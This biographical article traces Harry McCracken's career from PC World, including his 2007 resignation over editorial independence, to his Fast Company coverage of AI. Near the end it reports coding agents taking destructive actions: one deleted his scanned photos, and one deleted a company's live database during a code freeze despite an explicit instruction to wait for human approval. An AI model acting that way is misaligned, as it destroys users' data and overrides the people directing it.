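# Harry McCracken's career in technology journalism, from PC World to Fast Company

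## From hobbyist programmer to editor of PC World, up to 2008

Harry McCracken is an American technology journalist and the global technology editor of Fast Company, a business magazine. He edited PC World when it had the largest circulation of any computer magazine. He resigned in May 2007 in a dispute over who decided what the magazine could print, and returned eight days later. His career began with home computers that their owners programmed themselves and now includes generative AI.

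### Games, then reviews

McCracken went to school near Boston and as a teenager programmed the TRS-80, a microcomputer from the electronics chain Radio Shack. Around 1979 he wrote a crude slot-machine game and uploaded it to a bulletin board, a computer that other hobbyists dialed into by telephone. At sixteen he wrote a bigger game, *Arctic Adventure*. It was a text adventure, in which the program describes a place in words and the player types short commands such as GET SHOVEL. His model was Scott Adams, a pioneer of the form on the TRS-80. Players win Adams's games by collecting treasures, but in McCracken's, according to bluerenga.blog's *Arctic Adventure 1981* (2021), they trade the treasures to a storekeeper for supplies they need to get back to base.

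He sold the game to Bob Liddil, who ran a software company called the Programmer's Guild and had once visited a TRS-80 users' group that met at McCracken's school. Liddil printed it in 1981 in *The Captain 80 Book of BASIC Adventures*, a collection of programs for readers to type in. The book included a short, mostly invented biography of McCracken. According to PC Gamer's *Developer returns to game after four decades, discovers and fixes typo*, it gave his age as fifteen when he was seventeen, and falsely described him as taking computer courses and playing Dungeons & Dragons. McCracken got his fee but no copy of the book. The only response he received came from someone at Liddil's company, who told him that a bug made the game unwinnable. When he typed the five and a half pages of code back in in 2021, he found a more serious problem. A character string was missing a zero, so the program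 could not interpret the player's commands. He does not know whether he or an editor made the mistake.

Selling a game as a printed listing was common then. A writer for Kotaku Australia remembers that early computer magazines were full of such code, and that typing in a game took hours, with several more spent looking for the mistake if it didn't work.

McCracken's other early machine was the Atari 400, a home computer with a flat membrane instead of moving keys. The notes to *Harry McCracken, Technology Journalist*, a podcast interview from September 27, 2016, quote him as saying it had "maybe the worst keyboard in the history of computing." He did not remember having trouble with it, though, perhaps because programming is "generally speaking, not about the speed at which you type." He started a game that he hoped to publish through the Atari Program Exchange, Atari's outlet for customers'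 programs, but never finished it. PC Gamer mentions two games after *Arctic Adventure*, one of which sold, and this may be the other.

By then he was finding that he liked freelance writing more. In *McCracken's Top 13 Covers*, an annotated selection for an online computer museum, he recalls selling reviews of a couple of TRS-80 games to his favorite magazine, Creative Computing, a few months after he left high school. They ran in October 1982. "It was the first time I ever got paid for writing," he says. His fee for *Arctic Adventure* had been for code. He has a history degree from Boston University, and he also edited Animato, a magazine about cartoons. In 1991 he got what he calls his "first real job in computer publishing," as reviews editor of Computer Buying World.

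### Who read the magazines, and who paid for them

That magazine's name fairly describes what the trade had become. Early computer magazines gave hobbyists programs to type and techniques to copy. *Creative Computing*, a history of the magazine that first paid McCracken, dates the magazine's first advertising to the November/December 1976 issue. By 1978, two-thirds of its subscribers were hobbyists and the rest were educators. Once most people bought finished software and ready-made machines, they needed magazines to compare products and explain how to get them working. A magazine's staff could try a dozen PCs side by side, which someone about to spend a month's pay on one could not do.

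Advertising posed a problem for these magazines because the companies with the strongest reason to advertise in PC World were the ones whose products its staff were grading. Makers of computers, printers and software bought advertising to reach readers who were about to buy those products. IDG (International Data Group), which published PC World, openly used this as a selling point, promising advertisers in a May 2007 press release that the magazine reached 4.3 million "purchase influencers."

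The magazine could therefore lose an advertiser over a harsh review, but a soft one would mislead readers, and enough soft ones would drive them away, leaving a smaller audience to sell to advertisers. Chen and Lam made that commercial argument in *Incorruptible Editor McCracken Resigns from PC World*, published on the gadget site Gizmodo in 2007. They wrote that nobody wants to read corrupt reviews, so an executive who softens them to please advertisers damages the business he means to help. To prevent this, publications usually have executives run the business side and sell the advertising space, while an editor-in-chief has the final say over what they print.

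How often executives crossed that line is hard to establish, and the two accounts here are personal recollections. Churbuck (2007), in *Editor in Chief Harry McCracken Returns to PC World*, wrote that the computer trade press had a terrible reputation in the 1980s, when he worked at the trade paper PC Week. In 1989 a Wall Street Journal reporter asked him about rumors of graft and advertiser pressure. He recalled that he never saw any, or was too naive to notice. Another veteran of the magazines, in *Editor Harry McCracken (PC World) Resigns* (2007), had not faced improper pressure either, but had learned that such freedom was "more unusual than not." Churbuck's blog also hints at how much coverage mattered to manufacturers. By 2007 he worked for the PC maker Lenovo, and that same week he thanked PC Magazine, a rival of PC World, for naming a Lenovo laptop its Editors' Choice.

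McCracken rose through editorial jobs at IDG, PC World's publisher. IDG was a private company that had covered the technology industry since 1964 and also published Computerworld, InfoWorld and Macworld. By May 2007 he had been with IDG for sixteen years and with PC World for twelve. According to his biography on Technologizer, the website he founded in 2008, he spent "almost fourteen happy years" at PC World. Both counts fit if he joined the magazine in the second half of 1994. Accounts differ on whether he became editor-in-chief in 2003 or 2004. The later date fits better if he spent ten of those years in other editorial posts and four in charge.

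PC World's paid subscriptions had peaked at just over a million in February 1999, before he took over the magazine. By 2006 it guaranteed advertisers a circulation of 750,000, still more than any other computer magazine. Its website, which he also edited, drew 6.8 million visitors a month by spring 2007.

### The resignation and return of May 2007

Colin Crawford became chief executive of PC World around the start of April 2007. He had run Macworld from 1994 to 2003 and had since held corporate posts at IDG. Within about a month, he and McCracken had fallen out. Reports of the dispute centered on a draft article titled "Ten Things We Hate About Apple."

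McCracken resigned on Tuesday, May 1, the date given in Krazit's CNET report *PC World editor resigns over apparent ad pressure* (2007) and MediaPost's *Bad Apple* (2007). AppleInsider's *PC World editor quits during dispute over Apple story* gives the day as Wednesday, probably because he told his staff that afternoon.

McCracken confirmed very little when reporters reached him that Wednesday, May 2. He told Krazit that he had resigned over disagreements with management but would not describe them. He told Wired, which had the story first, of "fundamental disagreements" with Crawford. Chen and Lam of Gizmodo quoted him as having left over "a disagreement about editorial stuff." He added that he was not angry at anyone, still admired IDG and would probably go on writing for the magazine. By his account, the dispute was about what PC World published, but he did not mention Apple or advertisers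 in any of these statements.

Those details came from anonymous sources. According to AppleInsider, Wired's sources at PC World said that Crawford had killed the Apple article and refused to compromise, and that McCracken then said "no way" and walked out. One of them described the article as a light piece that teased Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, in familiar ways. The sources also said Crawford had told editors that their product reviews were too critical of vendors, especially advertisers, and that they had to be nicer. They said that when Crawford was at Macworld, Jobs used to phone him whenever he had a problem with a story the magazine was about to run. Three unnamed sources told CNET that McCracken said at the staff meeting that he was leaving because Crawford was pressing him to avoid stories critical of major advertisers.

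AppleInsider was too generous in treating the CNET report as independent verification of Wired's. CNET's sources were good evidence of the reason McCracken gave his staff, but weaker evidence of what Crawford had said to him. Krazit's only source for the killed Apple draft was Wired. Some of the same employees may also have talked to both reporters.

Crawford denied in an email to CNET that advertiser pressure had played any part in McCracken's resignation. On his blog, he called the press reports inaccurate and wrote, "I hold editorial integrity in the highest regard." An IDG representative confirmed to CNET that McCracken had resigned but declined to discuss personnel matters.

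Wired reported that Crawford met the staff after McCracken had left and told them that the marketing department would play a greater role in the editorial process. According to the same report, which Krazit summarized a week later, Crawford attributed the dispute to several stories, whereas an IDG representative had blamed the Apple article alone. Neither explanation establishes whether advertisers were involved, but if Wired's account of the meeting is accurate, the change Crawford announced was close to what the unnamed sources had been complaining about.

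Other technology writers mostly took McCracken's side. On Thursday, May 3, *PC World provides a lesson about editorial independence* (2007) described the affair as, for a professional journalist, "one of the ugliest stories imaginable." John Gruber (2007), of the Apple blog Daring Fireball, was less respectful of the article itself. On Friday he highlighted a comment from a PC World employee who, while defending McCracken, explained that the list was only for the website, that the staff were "under a lot of pressure to attract more traffic," and that "fluff" was as good a word as any for such pieces. So the editors were under commercial pressure too, and the article McCracken reportedly quit over was partly a product of it.

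PC World published the article on Monday, May 7, with McCracken still gone. The complaints were familiar, such as Apple's secrecy about its plans (number two) and its round "hockey puck" mouse of 1998 (number eight). Gizmodo's *PC World Publishes Tame "10 Things We Hate About Apple" Story* also lists the "i" in product names, the lack of Blu-ray drives, the shortage of games and an iBook laptop that looked like a toilet seat. A companion piece gave ten things to love about Apple, and an editors' note presented the pair as conversation starters and "not weighty journalism." Gizmodo's writer wondered whether someone had softened the text, and whether the staff had thrown the "love" list together after the fuss. It is impossible to know without the draft. Accounts of the note also differ. Gizmodo found no reference in it to the controversy, while Gruber (2007) wrote that the introduction mentioned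 the dispute but explained nothing.

Gruber thought both lists were insipid and sensibly concluded that the fight had been about editorial authority rather than the content of the articles. If the sources were right about Crawford's remarks on reviews, the dispute mattered well beyond one list, because an editor who gave in over a joke about a mouse would have struggled to defend a bad score for an advertiser's laptop.

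On Wednesday, May 9, Robert Carrigan, the president of IDG Communications, told the staff that McCracken would stay as "vice-president, editor in chief." Crawford would return to IDG's corporate management as executive vice president, online. IDG would look for a new chief executive for PC World and Macworld, as Engadget's *McCracken returns as PC World editor in chief* also reported. Krazit (2007), in *PC World editor returns as IDG exec reassigned*, noted that Crawford's blog post on the affair had disappeared and that he had apologized to the editorial staff "for the incident." Chen and Lam, in *PC World Editor Harry McCracken Returns Victorious*, wrote that he apologized for killing the story, which would amount to admitting that he killed it. Crawford does not seem to have conceded the point about advertisers in either version.

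Chen and Lam reported that McCracken returned on the condition that "editors were allowed to be editors." He would not say whether Crawford's move was part of the terms. He thanked Carrigan and Patrick McGovern, IDG's founder and chairman, for their support, and told Krazit that the resignation "became a far larger statement about editorial independence than I thought." Explanations of why IDG reversed itself are mostly guesswork. Chen and Lam credited readers' anger online, while Churbuck said that no big technology publisher could risk losing readers or having people doubt its ethics.

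### Awards and departure

In 2008 American Business Media, a trade association of business publishers, gave McCracken its Timothy White Award for editorial integrity in recognition of his resignation. It also gave his Techlog columns that year's Jesse H. Neal Award for best editorial or signed column. The magazine-industry newsletter min had given his PCWorld.com blog a prize in 2006 and named him one of its 21 "Most Intriguing People" in 2007, which he writes startled him.

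He left PC World on June 2, 2008, just under thirteen months after his return, and then founded Technologizer. Steve Fox succeeded him as the magazine's top editor with the December issue.

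## Technologizer, Time and his writing on the history of computing

### Why he started his own site

When McCracken gave notice at PC World in May 2008, he said the magazine would be fine without him but complained about his own job. "I don't get to spend as much time with the products," he told the newsletter min, as quoted in Talking Biz News's *PC World editor quits — again* (2008). He stayed on as a contributing editor.

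The fight over the Apple article a year earlier may have played some part, but he didn't cite it. The closest he came was titling the post that introduced his new site *My Declaration of Independence*. He would own and run Technologizer himself. "If you don't like it, you'll know who to blame," he wrote. The site would cover personal technology, with hands-on tests whenever possible.

Advertising funded Technologizer. McCracken left the ad sales to Federated Media, a company run by John Battelle, a founder of Wired, which already sold ads for many of the biggest blogs. According to the launch announcement, which Talking Biz News carried, McCracken kept full control over what the site published. As at PC World, other people sold the ads, but no chief executive could now kill an article. He might still have to review his advertisers' products, though, and a small new business was less able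 than IDG to withstand the loss of an advertiser who took offense.

PC Pitstop, which makes PC maintenance software, also ran his columns in its newsletters. He wrote a weekly column for Time.com, according to his HuffPost biography.

He began posting almost daily in the summer of 2008. Readers could talk in forums he had set up on Ning, a service for building small social networks. His most popular early post was about Microsoft's defense of its much-criticized operating system, Windows Vista. Alongside news and reviews, he published long articles under the label "tech nostalgia," on subjects such as the origins of Windows and the greatest error messages of all time. In 2009 the personal-finance publisher Kiplinger's named him the best "tech gadget guru," and the site TechRepublic ranked him first among technology people to follow on Twitter. Two of his nostalgia articles won journalism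 prizes in 2011. One on the word "fanboy" won a Maggie Award from the Western Publications Association, and one on a Polaroid camera won best online article in min's Editorial and Design Awards.

### Time, 2012 to 2014

On February 9, 2012, McCracken announced that he would become an editor at large for Time, writing about personal technology in print and online. Technologizer moved with him and became part of Time.com. His biography dates the job from that February, but in *The Land Beyond TIME* (2014), the post announcing his departure, he counts back twenty-five months, which puts the start around the beginning of May 2012. He probably started in the spring, after the February announcement.

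McCracken's last day at Time was Friday, May 30, 2014. The June date in some sources may come from his Time author page, where the latest article is dated June 26. The page also lists fourteen pieces from his last eighteen days on the staff, including a review of a Sony tablet, an account of a ride in one of Google's self-driving cars and a report on two small Bluetooth speakers that could now play in unison.

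McCracken wrote fondly of the job, in which he had interviewed Larry Page of Google and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. But he promised the newly independent Technologizer would have more "slow-cooked insight" and that he would spend less time "frantically cranking out brief stories." He also warned readers it might not be his full-time work for long, and in July he joined Fast Company.

### Where "fanboy" came from

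McCracken had for years been writing articles that he developed slowly. In May 2010 he set out to learn where the word "fanboy" came from and how it had become the standard insult for anyone who praised a product online. Kotaku republished the article as *Fanboy! How an Innocuous Word Turned Abrasive*.

Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary both dated the word "fanboy" to 1919, when a newspaper wrote of baseball "fan boys." Oxford's next example was from 1985, but McCracken found one from 1973, a fanzine called *Fanboy* that appeared at a Chicago comics convention. The underground cartoonist Jay Lynch and his collaborator Glenn Bray had credited it to two overserious fans they had invented. Lynch told McCracken that they printed eleven copies, and that he had made the word out of "fan" and "funboy," a put-down he remembered from his youth in Florida. Lynch's friend Robert Crumb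 then used it in a comic strip for the Village Voice, and comics collectors took it up, often to make fun of themselves.

Finding out when "fanboy" reached technology was harder, because McCracken had to look for places where the word was missing. He found no uses of it in an online archive of thousands of articles from 1980s computer magazines, or in a popular newsgroup of the same period. He had also kept thousands of posts from BIX, an online service he had used in the late 1980s and early 1990s, in which comics fans used the word politely. The earliest technological insult he cites is a 1996 reference to "Bill Gates fanboys." He concluded that people had since used the word so freely that it no longer hurt. He thought it was even a compliment to a company, since it meant that some customers were very happy, and he warned RadioShack that almost nobody had ever written "RadioShack fanboy."

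He also told the dictionary makers that they "blew it." Jesse Sheidlower of the Oxford English Dictionary replied, in a message that Zimmer (2010) quoted in *Fanboy (UNCLASSIFIED)*, that the dictionary's definition had already made clear that the 1919 sense was different. *Fanboy* (2010), a post on the etymology site Wordorigins.org, called the 1973 fanzine an important find but said that Lynch "almost certainly did not coin the word" and that the old and new senses were plainly related. The linguist Ben Zimmer was more impressed, calling McCracken's article an "excellent historical analysis" in Language Log's *Fanboys*.

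The critics have the stronger case on who coined the word. Lynch's memory, thirty-seven years later, is decent evidence of how he came up with it but can't show that nobody had used it before him. McCracken's searches are better evidence on that question, at least for material digitized by 2010.

### Two old gadgets, bought and used

The Polaroid article began with a leather-covered SX-70 that McCracken spotted in an antique mall. The folding camera, which Polaroid introduced in 1972, was the first to eject a picture that developed in daylight, with nothing for the photographer to time or peel apart. McCracken (2011) asked what makes a gadget great. In 2005 he had helped choose a list of the fifty greatest gadgets, with the Sony Walkman first, the iPod second and the SX-70 eighth, and he now suspected that sales had counted for too much.

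McCracken bought an SX-70 and shot several packs of film with it. He read old manuals, two books about Polaroid and its founder, Edwin Land, and magazine covers and stock-market stories from the 1970s. He also interviewed people who had worked for Land, including Phil Baker, who ran Polaroid's test lab when the camera came out. Land had unveiled the SX-70 by pulling it from his jacket pocket, and Baker passed on a rumor that Land had suits made for the purpose. McCracken tried the same thing with his own jacket and nearly burst the seams, so he found the rumor believable.

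Land had told the audience that photography would never be the same, and much of the press agreed. But some film packs had batteries too weak to run the camera. Baker's tests had also shown that people had trouble focusing it, which he estimated spoiled 30 percent of photos. Polaroid shipped it anyway, partly because nobody liked to tell Land that it was imperfect. The company expected to sell a million in 1973 but sold 415,000, and its share price fell by 90 percent in about two years. Polaroid had a hit in 1977 with the OneStep, a $39.95 plastic model that used the same film.

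McCracken still thinks the SX-70 was the greater product. He judges by how close a product comes to magic, and points out that no digital camera of 2011 could produce a print of that size and beauty moments after the shot. He presents this as a matter of taste. The comparison he makes throughout the article between Land and Steve Jobs is less certain. He admits he knows of no evidence that Jobs copied Land's launches. His strongest source is Tom Hughes, who worked for both Polaroid and Apple, took Jobs to meet Land and believed that Land had influenced Jobs a great deal.

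A year later he did much the same with Apple's Newton MessagePad, a 1993 handheld computer meant to read its owner's handwriting. People remembered it as a joke, but he noticed that most of them, like him, had never used one. He was a technology journalist when it launched and worked nearby, but hadn't bothered to go to the event. For Time's *Newton, Reconsidered* (2012), he bought a first-generation model on eBay that nobody seemed to have ever switched on, and used it for six weeks. When he turned it on, its date was set to January 1993, and he had to tap the screen 230 times to change it to the current one.

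He then compared his notes with reviews from 1993. Critics had complained about the batteries, which lasted him a couple of weeks and seemed fine to him because he was used to charging a phone every day. They hadn't complained about the screen, which he found terrible. He agreed with the popular memory that the handwriting recognition was poor. The software matched what he wrote against a dictionary of 10,000 words and usually failed with anything that wasn't in it. Reviewers had called it the best handwriting recognition they had seen, and he thinks they were right, but he wrote that this "didn't really matter" because it "needed to be good enough to be useful."

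With Graffiti, an add-on program that read simplified letters one at a time, McCracken could write on the Newton quickly and almost without mistakes. Its maker, Palm, later put it into the Pilot, which was smaller and simpler than the Newton and started at $299, compared with $699 for the first Newton. The Pilot sold as well as Apple had hoped the Newton would. McCracken suggests that Apple might have saved the Newton by taking the same approach, but adds, "Or maybe not." In morrick.me's *A hands-on assessment of Apple's Newton MessagePad*, a longtime Newton owner was pleased that someone had finally bought one before explaining why it failed.

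McCracken judges a product's promises in much the same way in both articles. He gives credit for how far it went beyond earlier products, but he asks separately whether an ordinary buyer could get it to work, and he treats sales as a third question. A reviewer in 1993 who compared the Newton only with other machines that read handwriting would have been right to praise it but would still have misled his readers.

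Still, he was judging both products decades later, with hindsight, and he had ignored the Newton when it was new. His posts about tablets in the iPad's early days better show how he judged products at the time. When a PCWorld contributor called tablets a fad, he thought her view shortsighted. But in *What if There is No Tablet Market?* he conceded that the only solid evidence against her was the iPad's success, which didn't prove that people wanted tablets from other companies. In a piece for Big Think, he wrote that others may call him an early adopter but that he has never thought of himself as one.

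### BASIC and what went missing

The best-documented of McCracken's Time articles is his 2014 piece for the fiftieth anniversary of BASIC, a programming language he had used constantly. He and other hobbyists of his generation wrote their games in it. Two Dartmouth professors, John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz, first ran BASIC at 4 a.m. on May 1, 1964. In the article, McCracken examined why the language had mattered so much and what people lost when it disappeared from home computers.

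McCracken interviewed Kurtz and one of the students who had written the system BASIC ran on, as well as Paul Allen, who with Bill Gates had adapted the language for the first popular microcomputer. He also used documents from the time, including a 1967 report in which Kemeny and Kurtz said that 80 percent of the three classes to arrive since BASIC's invention would have written and corrected their own programs by the end of that academic year. Before BASIC, people generally handed a stack of punched cards to an operator and might wait until the next day for the result. At Dartmouth they typed a program at a terminal and got an answer within seconds, because the computer divided its time among many users. McCracken argues that this was personal computing before personal computers existed.

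McCracken discusses BASIC's fiercest critic, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1975 that the language left students "mentally mutilated beyond hope of regeneration." McCracken replies that Dijkstra thought programming was so hard that only gifted mathematicians should try it, so he was bound to dislike a language meant for everyone else. This answers the insult well but doesn't quite address the technical objection that BASIC's GOTO command let beginners jump around a program and tangle it. McCracken accepts that this happened but thinks it was worth it to get them started.

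Dartmouth (2014) quoted his closing judgment that the idea behind BASIC "ended up changing our culture forever." He also claims, more personally, that the world was better when almost everyone who used a PC dabbled in programming. His evidence doesn't establish this. As he says himself, many early owners bought a computer to learn to program it, so they were hardly typical of today's computer users.

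### Dormancy, revival and the end of the magazines

After McCracken joined Fast Company, he rarely posted on Technologizer. By early 2016 he had published only two articles there that he felt belonged nowhere else, both about people who had died. He then redirected the homepage to his magazine on Flipboard, an app for collecting articles, to keep the site current without writing anything. He explained in a later Technologizer post, *Hello Again*, that the experiment worked but he missed having the site. He undid the redirect, but continued to post only occasionally.

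Several of his more recent posts are about computer magazines, the business where he spent his early career. In *The End of Computer Magazines in America* (2023), he wrote about the last printed issues of Maximum PC and MacLife. Each had 98 pages and cost $9.99. In a passage that Talking Biz News quoted, he counted about one page of paid advertising between the two. In another 2023 post, *A 1983 look at the computer magazine wars*, he notes that PC Magazine's September 1983 issue had so many ads that it ran to 663 pages.

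In the piece on the last print issues, McCracken recalls that PC World did very well for a time after the web arrived, and he doesn't blame the web for a sudden collapse. He asks himself whether to mourn and answers "No—and yes." He thinks the age of computer magazines was great in a way that had nothing to do with paper, and that the web does most of the magazines' job better.

In January 2024, McCracken published much of *Flying Upside Down*, an unsold book proposal that David Bunnell wrote in the early 1990s. Bunnell, who died in 2016, had co-founded PC Magazine, PC World and Macworld. McCracken had the proposal digitized again, corrected it lightly and cut Bunnell's notes to publishers. Bunnell was a friend, and McCracken owed much of his career to the magazines the proposal described. He told readers that the account was one man's view. Bunnell acknowledged this too, writing that the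 facts "as I choose to remember them" supported him.

In the proposal, Bunnell says IDG would start Macworld only if Apple paid for it. Apple agreed to buy trial subscriptions for people who bought the first Macintosh computers, on a guaranteed schedule totaling $600,000. He also says Steve Jobs wanted the right to veto a new editor if the first one, Andrew Fluegelman, died. If that is right, Macworld depended from its first issue on the company it covered, more than twenty years before PC World's staff accused a former Macworld chief of going easy on advertisers. Fluegelman was still willing to challenge Apple, and before the launch he wrote to the Macintosh team urging them to postpone the machine until they had fixed its faults. They thanked him and went ahead. McCracken directed readers to other people's recollections of the magazines and to Bunnell's fifteen-part 2010 memoir of Macworld's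 founding, which he describes as "a mostly different account."

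## Fast Company and the growth of AI as a subject, 2014 to 2026

### The job

McCracken started at Fast Company as technology editor on July 21, 2014. In Adweek's *Harry McCracken Joins Fast Company*, he gave two reasons for choosing the magazine. The American Society of Magazine Editors had recently named it Magazine of the Year, which he took as recognition of its work in print and online. He also thought its staff were "scrappy, curious, and willing to experiment," and pointed to the specialized sites, such as Co.Design, that made up much of its web presence.

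He is now global technology editor and works from San Francisco. According to IFA, a Berlin electronics fair that lists him as a past speaker, he leads the magazine's technology coverage in print, online and at events. He also writes its newsletter Plugged In and has spoken at conferences including CES, South by Southwest and Web Summit. His colleague Mark Sullivan writes the magazine's AI newsletter, so McCracken doesn't have to cover every new model. His AI coverage has mostly been about the people who run the big technology companies and products he can try himself.

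### ChatGPT and the first TV cartoon

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, quickly became a major subject for technology journalists. Six weeks later Fast Company published *If ChatGPT doesn't get a better grasp of facts, nothing else matters*, which also ran in its Middle East edition. McCracken almost certainly wrote the article. Its author calls another Fast Company technology writer a colleague and tests the chatbot on the history of animation, a subject McCracken once edited a magazine about.

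The main test was to ask ChatGPT several times what the first TV cartoon was. It gave a different answer each time. One was *The Flintstones*, a real cartoon from 1960 but not the first. Another was *The Funk Popilin Show* of 1929, which never existed. ChatGPT also offered *The Adventures of Peg o' the Ring*, which it dated to 1933 and credited to the animator Max Fleischer. That was a live-action film serial from 1916, and Fleischer had nothing to do with it. The usual answer is *Crusader Rabbit*, from 1950, which ChatGPT mentioned in passing a couple of times.

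The author wasn't sure where Funk Popilin had come from. A language model builds an answer piece by piece, choosing with some randomness among words that would plausibly come next. So an invented title can fit as well as a real one, and a second try can produce a different title.

Asking again is a good test because contradictory answers reveal a problem even to someone who doesn't know the right one. But McCracken's example was a single question about an obscure subject, so it can't establish how often ChatGPT was wrong in general. He also concedes that there are a couple of earlier candidates than *Crusader Rabbit*. OpenAI had warned that the bot could "occasionally" produce incorrect answers. McCracken says it did so far more often, but he bases this only on his own experience.

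Some of the errors were harder to spot. For example, ChatGPT credited John Sculley, a former Apple chief executive, with the iPod, which came out eight years after he left the company. While other journalists were writing about students who might cheat on their homework, McCracken worried more that people using ChatGPT for honest research would believe such mistakes and repeat them until nobody could get them out of the record.

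McCracken was nevertheless amazed by ChatGPT and couldn't think of another new piece of computer science, including the first iPhone, that had seemed so "impossible at first blush." He recommended it for requests where facts mattered less. The journalist Casey Newton had asked it which styles of shoes every man should own and got a sensible list. Jared Newman, McCracken's colleague at Fast Company, had it make up bedtime stories starring his children. These examples rather undercut the headline, since they show that a chatbot with a poor grasp of facts could already be useful. For research, though, McCracken applied the same standard as in his piece on Apple's Newton, whose handwriting recognition was the best of its day but still not good enough to be useful.

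The January 2023 article expressed hope that GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, would be a breakthrough in accuracy. OpenAI released it that March. Chatbots have since become much more reliable, partly because they can now search the web before answering, but they still make things up.

### Google in a hurry, and a warning from Max Tegmark

In his ChatGPT article, McCracken had written that it was unsurprising that Google was "skittish" about adding anything similar to its search engine. Less than two years later, he described a company in a hurry in *The Future According to Google* (2024). The article, in Fast Company's Winter 2024–2025 issue, profiled Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Hassabis used to do some of his most fulfilling work in London between midnight and 3 a.m., when he could read scientific papers and think. Now much of his team was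 in Silicon Valley, eight hours behind, and wanted him on video calls during those hours.

Google had described itself for years as an AI-first company, but McCracken wrote in his feature that it had been "scrambling" since ChatGPT's launch to turn the technology into products. Microsoft, one of its many rivals, had put DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in charge of a new consumer AI unit. As part of the deal to hire him, Microsoft paid $650 million to license technology from Inflection AI, the startup he had co-founded after leaving Google. Google had good reason to hesitate in early 2023, because chatbots made so many errors, but its competitors went ahead anyway.

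In November 2024 McCracken interviewed Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Euronews (2024) reported Tegmark's views the same week. He was most frightened by artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than generative AI such as ChatGPT. AGI would match or surpass people across the whole range of mental abilities, and they might lose control of it. Tegmark rejected the idea that countries were in an arms race to build AGI first and called it "just a suicide race," since a country that builds a system it can't control has won nothing.

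Tegmark also talked about American politics, just after Donald Trump won the presidential election. He thought Republicans were instinctively hostile to any regulation, but gave Elon Musk credit for supporting a proposed AI law in California when Google and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not. Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Tegmark expected the repeal to make little difference because he considered the order "quite weak regulation." Trump repealed it in January 2025.

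McCracken does not appear to have said in print whether he agrees with Tegmark, or how he thinks governments should regulate AI.

### An app for one user

McCracken has been much more willing to give his own opinion of AI as a way to write software. As a teenager, he had written his games line by line in BASIC. In spring 2025 he tried vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI writes the code. He used Replit, a web-based service with an AI agent that can carry out tasks of many steps by itself, such as building and correcting an app. In about a week he had a notes app, which he named Doolee.

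In his article about it, McCracken recalled Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella telling him that Office users say they need only about 5 percent of its features. McCracken was building for "an intended user base of one" and "aimed only to please myself," he wrote, so he didn't have to guess which 5 percent customers wanted.

Deliyannis (2025) started a discussion of the article, under its title *How I wrote the notes app of my dreams (no coding required)*, on a forum for people who use outlining and note-taking software. Andy Brice, a programmer with several products of his own, compared the gap between a personal app and a commercial product to the gap between a garden shed and a cathedral. He didn't expect vibe coding to take over commercial development before he retired. He responded to Nadella's figure by saying that Office users "all use a *different* 5%." He admitted that he hadn't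 tried vibe coding. He later admitted that programmers were a little defensive because they feared for their jobs, but said he was mostly weary of hype after a few decades in the business.

Brice's remark about the 5 percent is a good argument against selling a stripped-down Office, but it also supports McCracken's case. If everyone needs different features, no company can sell one small program that suits everyone, so a person who wants a small program may have to make it. A forum member called Mirce, who knew no programming language, had done that with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Mirce started with little browser tools, such as one that removed line breaks from copied text. After perhaps three weeks, Mirce had an app with about 95 percent of the features he or she had failed to find in twenty years of trying other people's notes apps. Another member couldn't work out how McCracken used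 Doolee for any practical purpose, "and yet clearly he does!", but this matters little because the app was intended for only one user.

Fast Company's *Why vibecoding your own apps is so amazing—and exasperating* is evidently McCracken's sequel, since its author had also spent months building his dream notes app with Replit's agent. He had started a second app, which worked out where his grandmother's old photographs had been taken. At some point the agent deleted more than a thousand of the scanned pictures. According to Jawbreaker's *The Double-Edged Sword of Vibecoding*, a one-minute podcast about the article, the agent's message to him said "your image files are missing, and I cannot restore them." He had backups and uploaded the pictures again.

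He had also asked for a login system for the notes app. The agent set the default password to "password123" and put a hint for it on the home screen. This met his request but was useless, and a human engineer would have known without being told that a login should keep strangers out. McCracken started over and gave the agent painstaking instructions for two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

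Brice's shed and cathedral analogy is most useful here, although Brice was talking about commercial products. An app for one person can do without most features, and nobody else will complain if it is ugly. But if it's on the web, it needs security as much as a commercial product does, and its owner's files are just as easy to lose.

McCracken paid $25 a month for his Replit plan. According to Fast Company, he spent hundreds of dollars in total on the notes app and about $40 on the photo app. He loved both apps and found the process magical. But he concluded that an AI tool doesn't build up knowledge the way a human engineer does and can make stupid decisions about looking after data, so a user has to watch it closely. He hoped the process would one day be as enjoyable but less painful.

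Watching the agent closely might not have been enough. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Replit's agent had deleted a company's live database while a software engineer was trying the service. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the program, and the engineer had explicitly told the agent not to proceed without human approval. When he questioned it, its replies described unauthorized commands and a "panic" over empty results. Those replies are weak evidence of why it happened, because the same system generated them. But the case suggests that even clear instructions offer limited protection. McCracken's photographs survived because there was a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

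Michael Truell, who runs the company behind the coding assistant Cursor, made a related criticism that December, warning about vibe coders who don't look at the code. Fortune reported his view that Cursor let experts work on the details themselves and hand over whole tasks when they wanted to. Truell was selling the alternative he recommended, and investors had recently valued his company at $29.3 billion. Still, the password is a fair example of the problem he described.

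McCracken's complaints are one user's impressions of Replit in 2025. Coding agents have improved a lot since then. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that they had already become reliable enough for software engineers to use every day, and that vibe coding reached a turning point for computer games in October 2026. He had made a strategy game in which nearby devices stay synchronized by sending each other sounds. He was a little embarrassed that he had made it fun by telling Anthropic's Claude to "Make it a LOT more fun." Because a game like that doesn't handle irreplaceable photographs, it is better evidence that agents have become good at building things than that people can trust them with their files.

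McCracken has kept going too. In 2026 he built a word processor, Doolee Write, this time with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Hassabis again, May 2026

By 2026, AI dominated even the product launches that technology journalists had always covered. In May, Google filled the three-hour opening presentation of I/O, its annual developer conference, with AI additions to Search, Gmail, YouTube, Android and more. McCracken interviewed Hassabis that week for *Demis Hassabis isn't shying away from AI's biggest questions* (2026), a Plugged In column in Fast Company.

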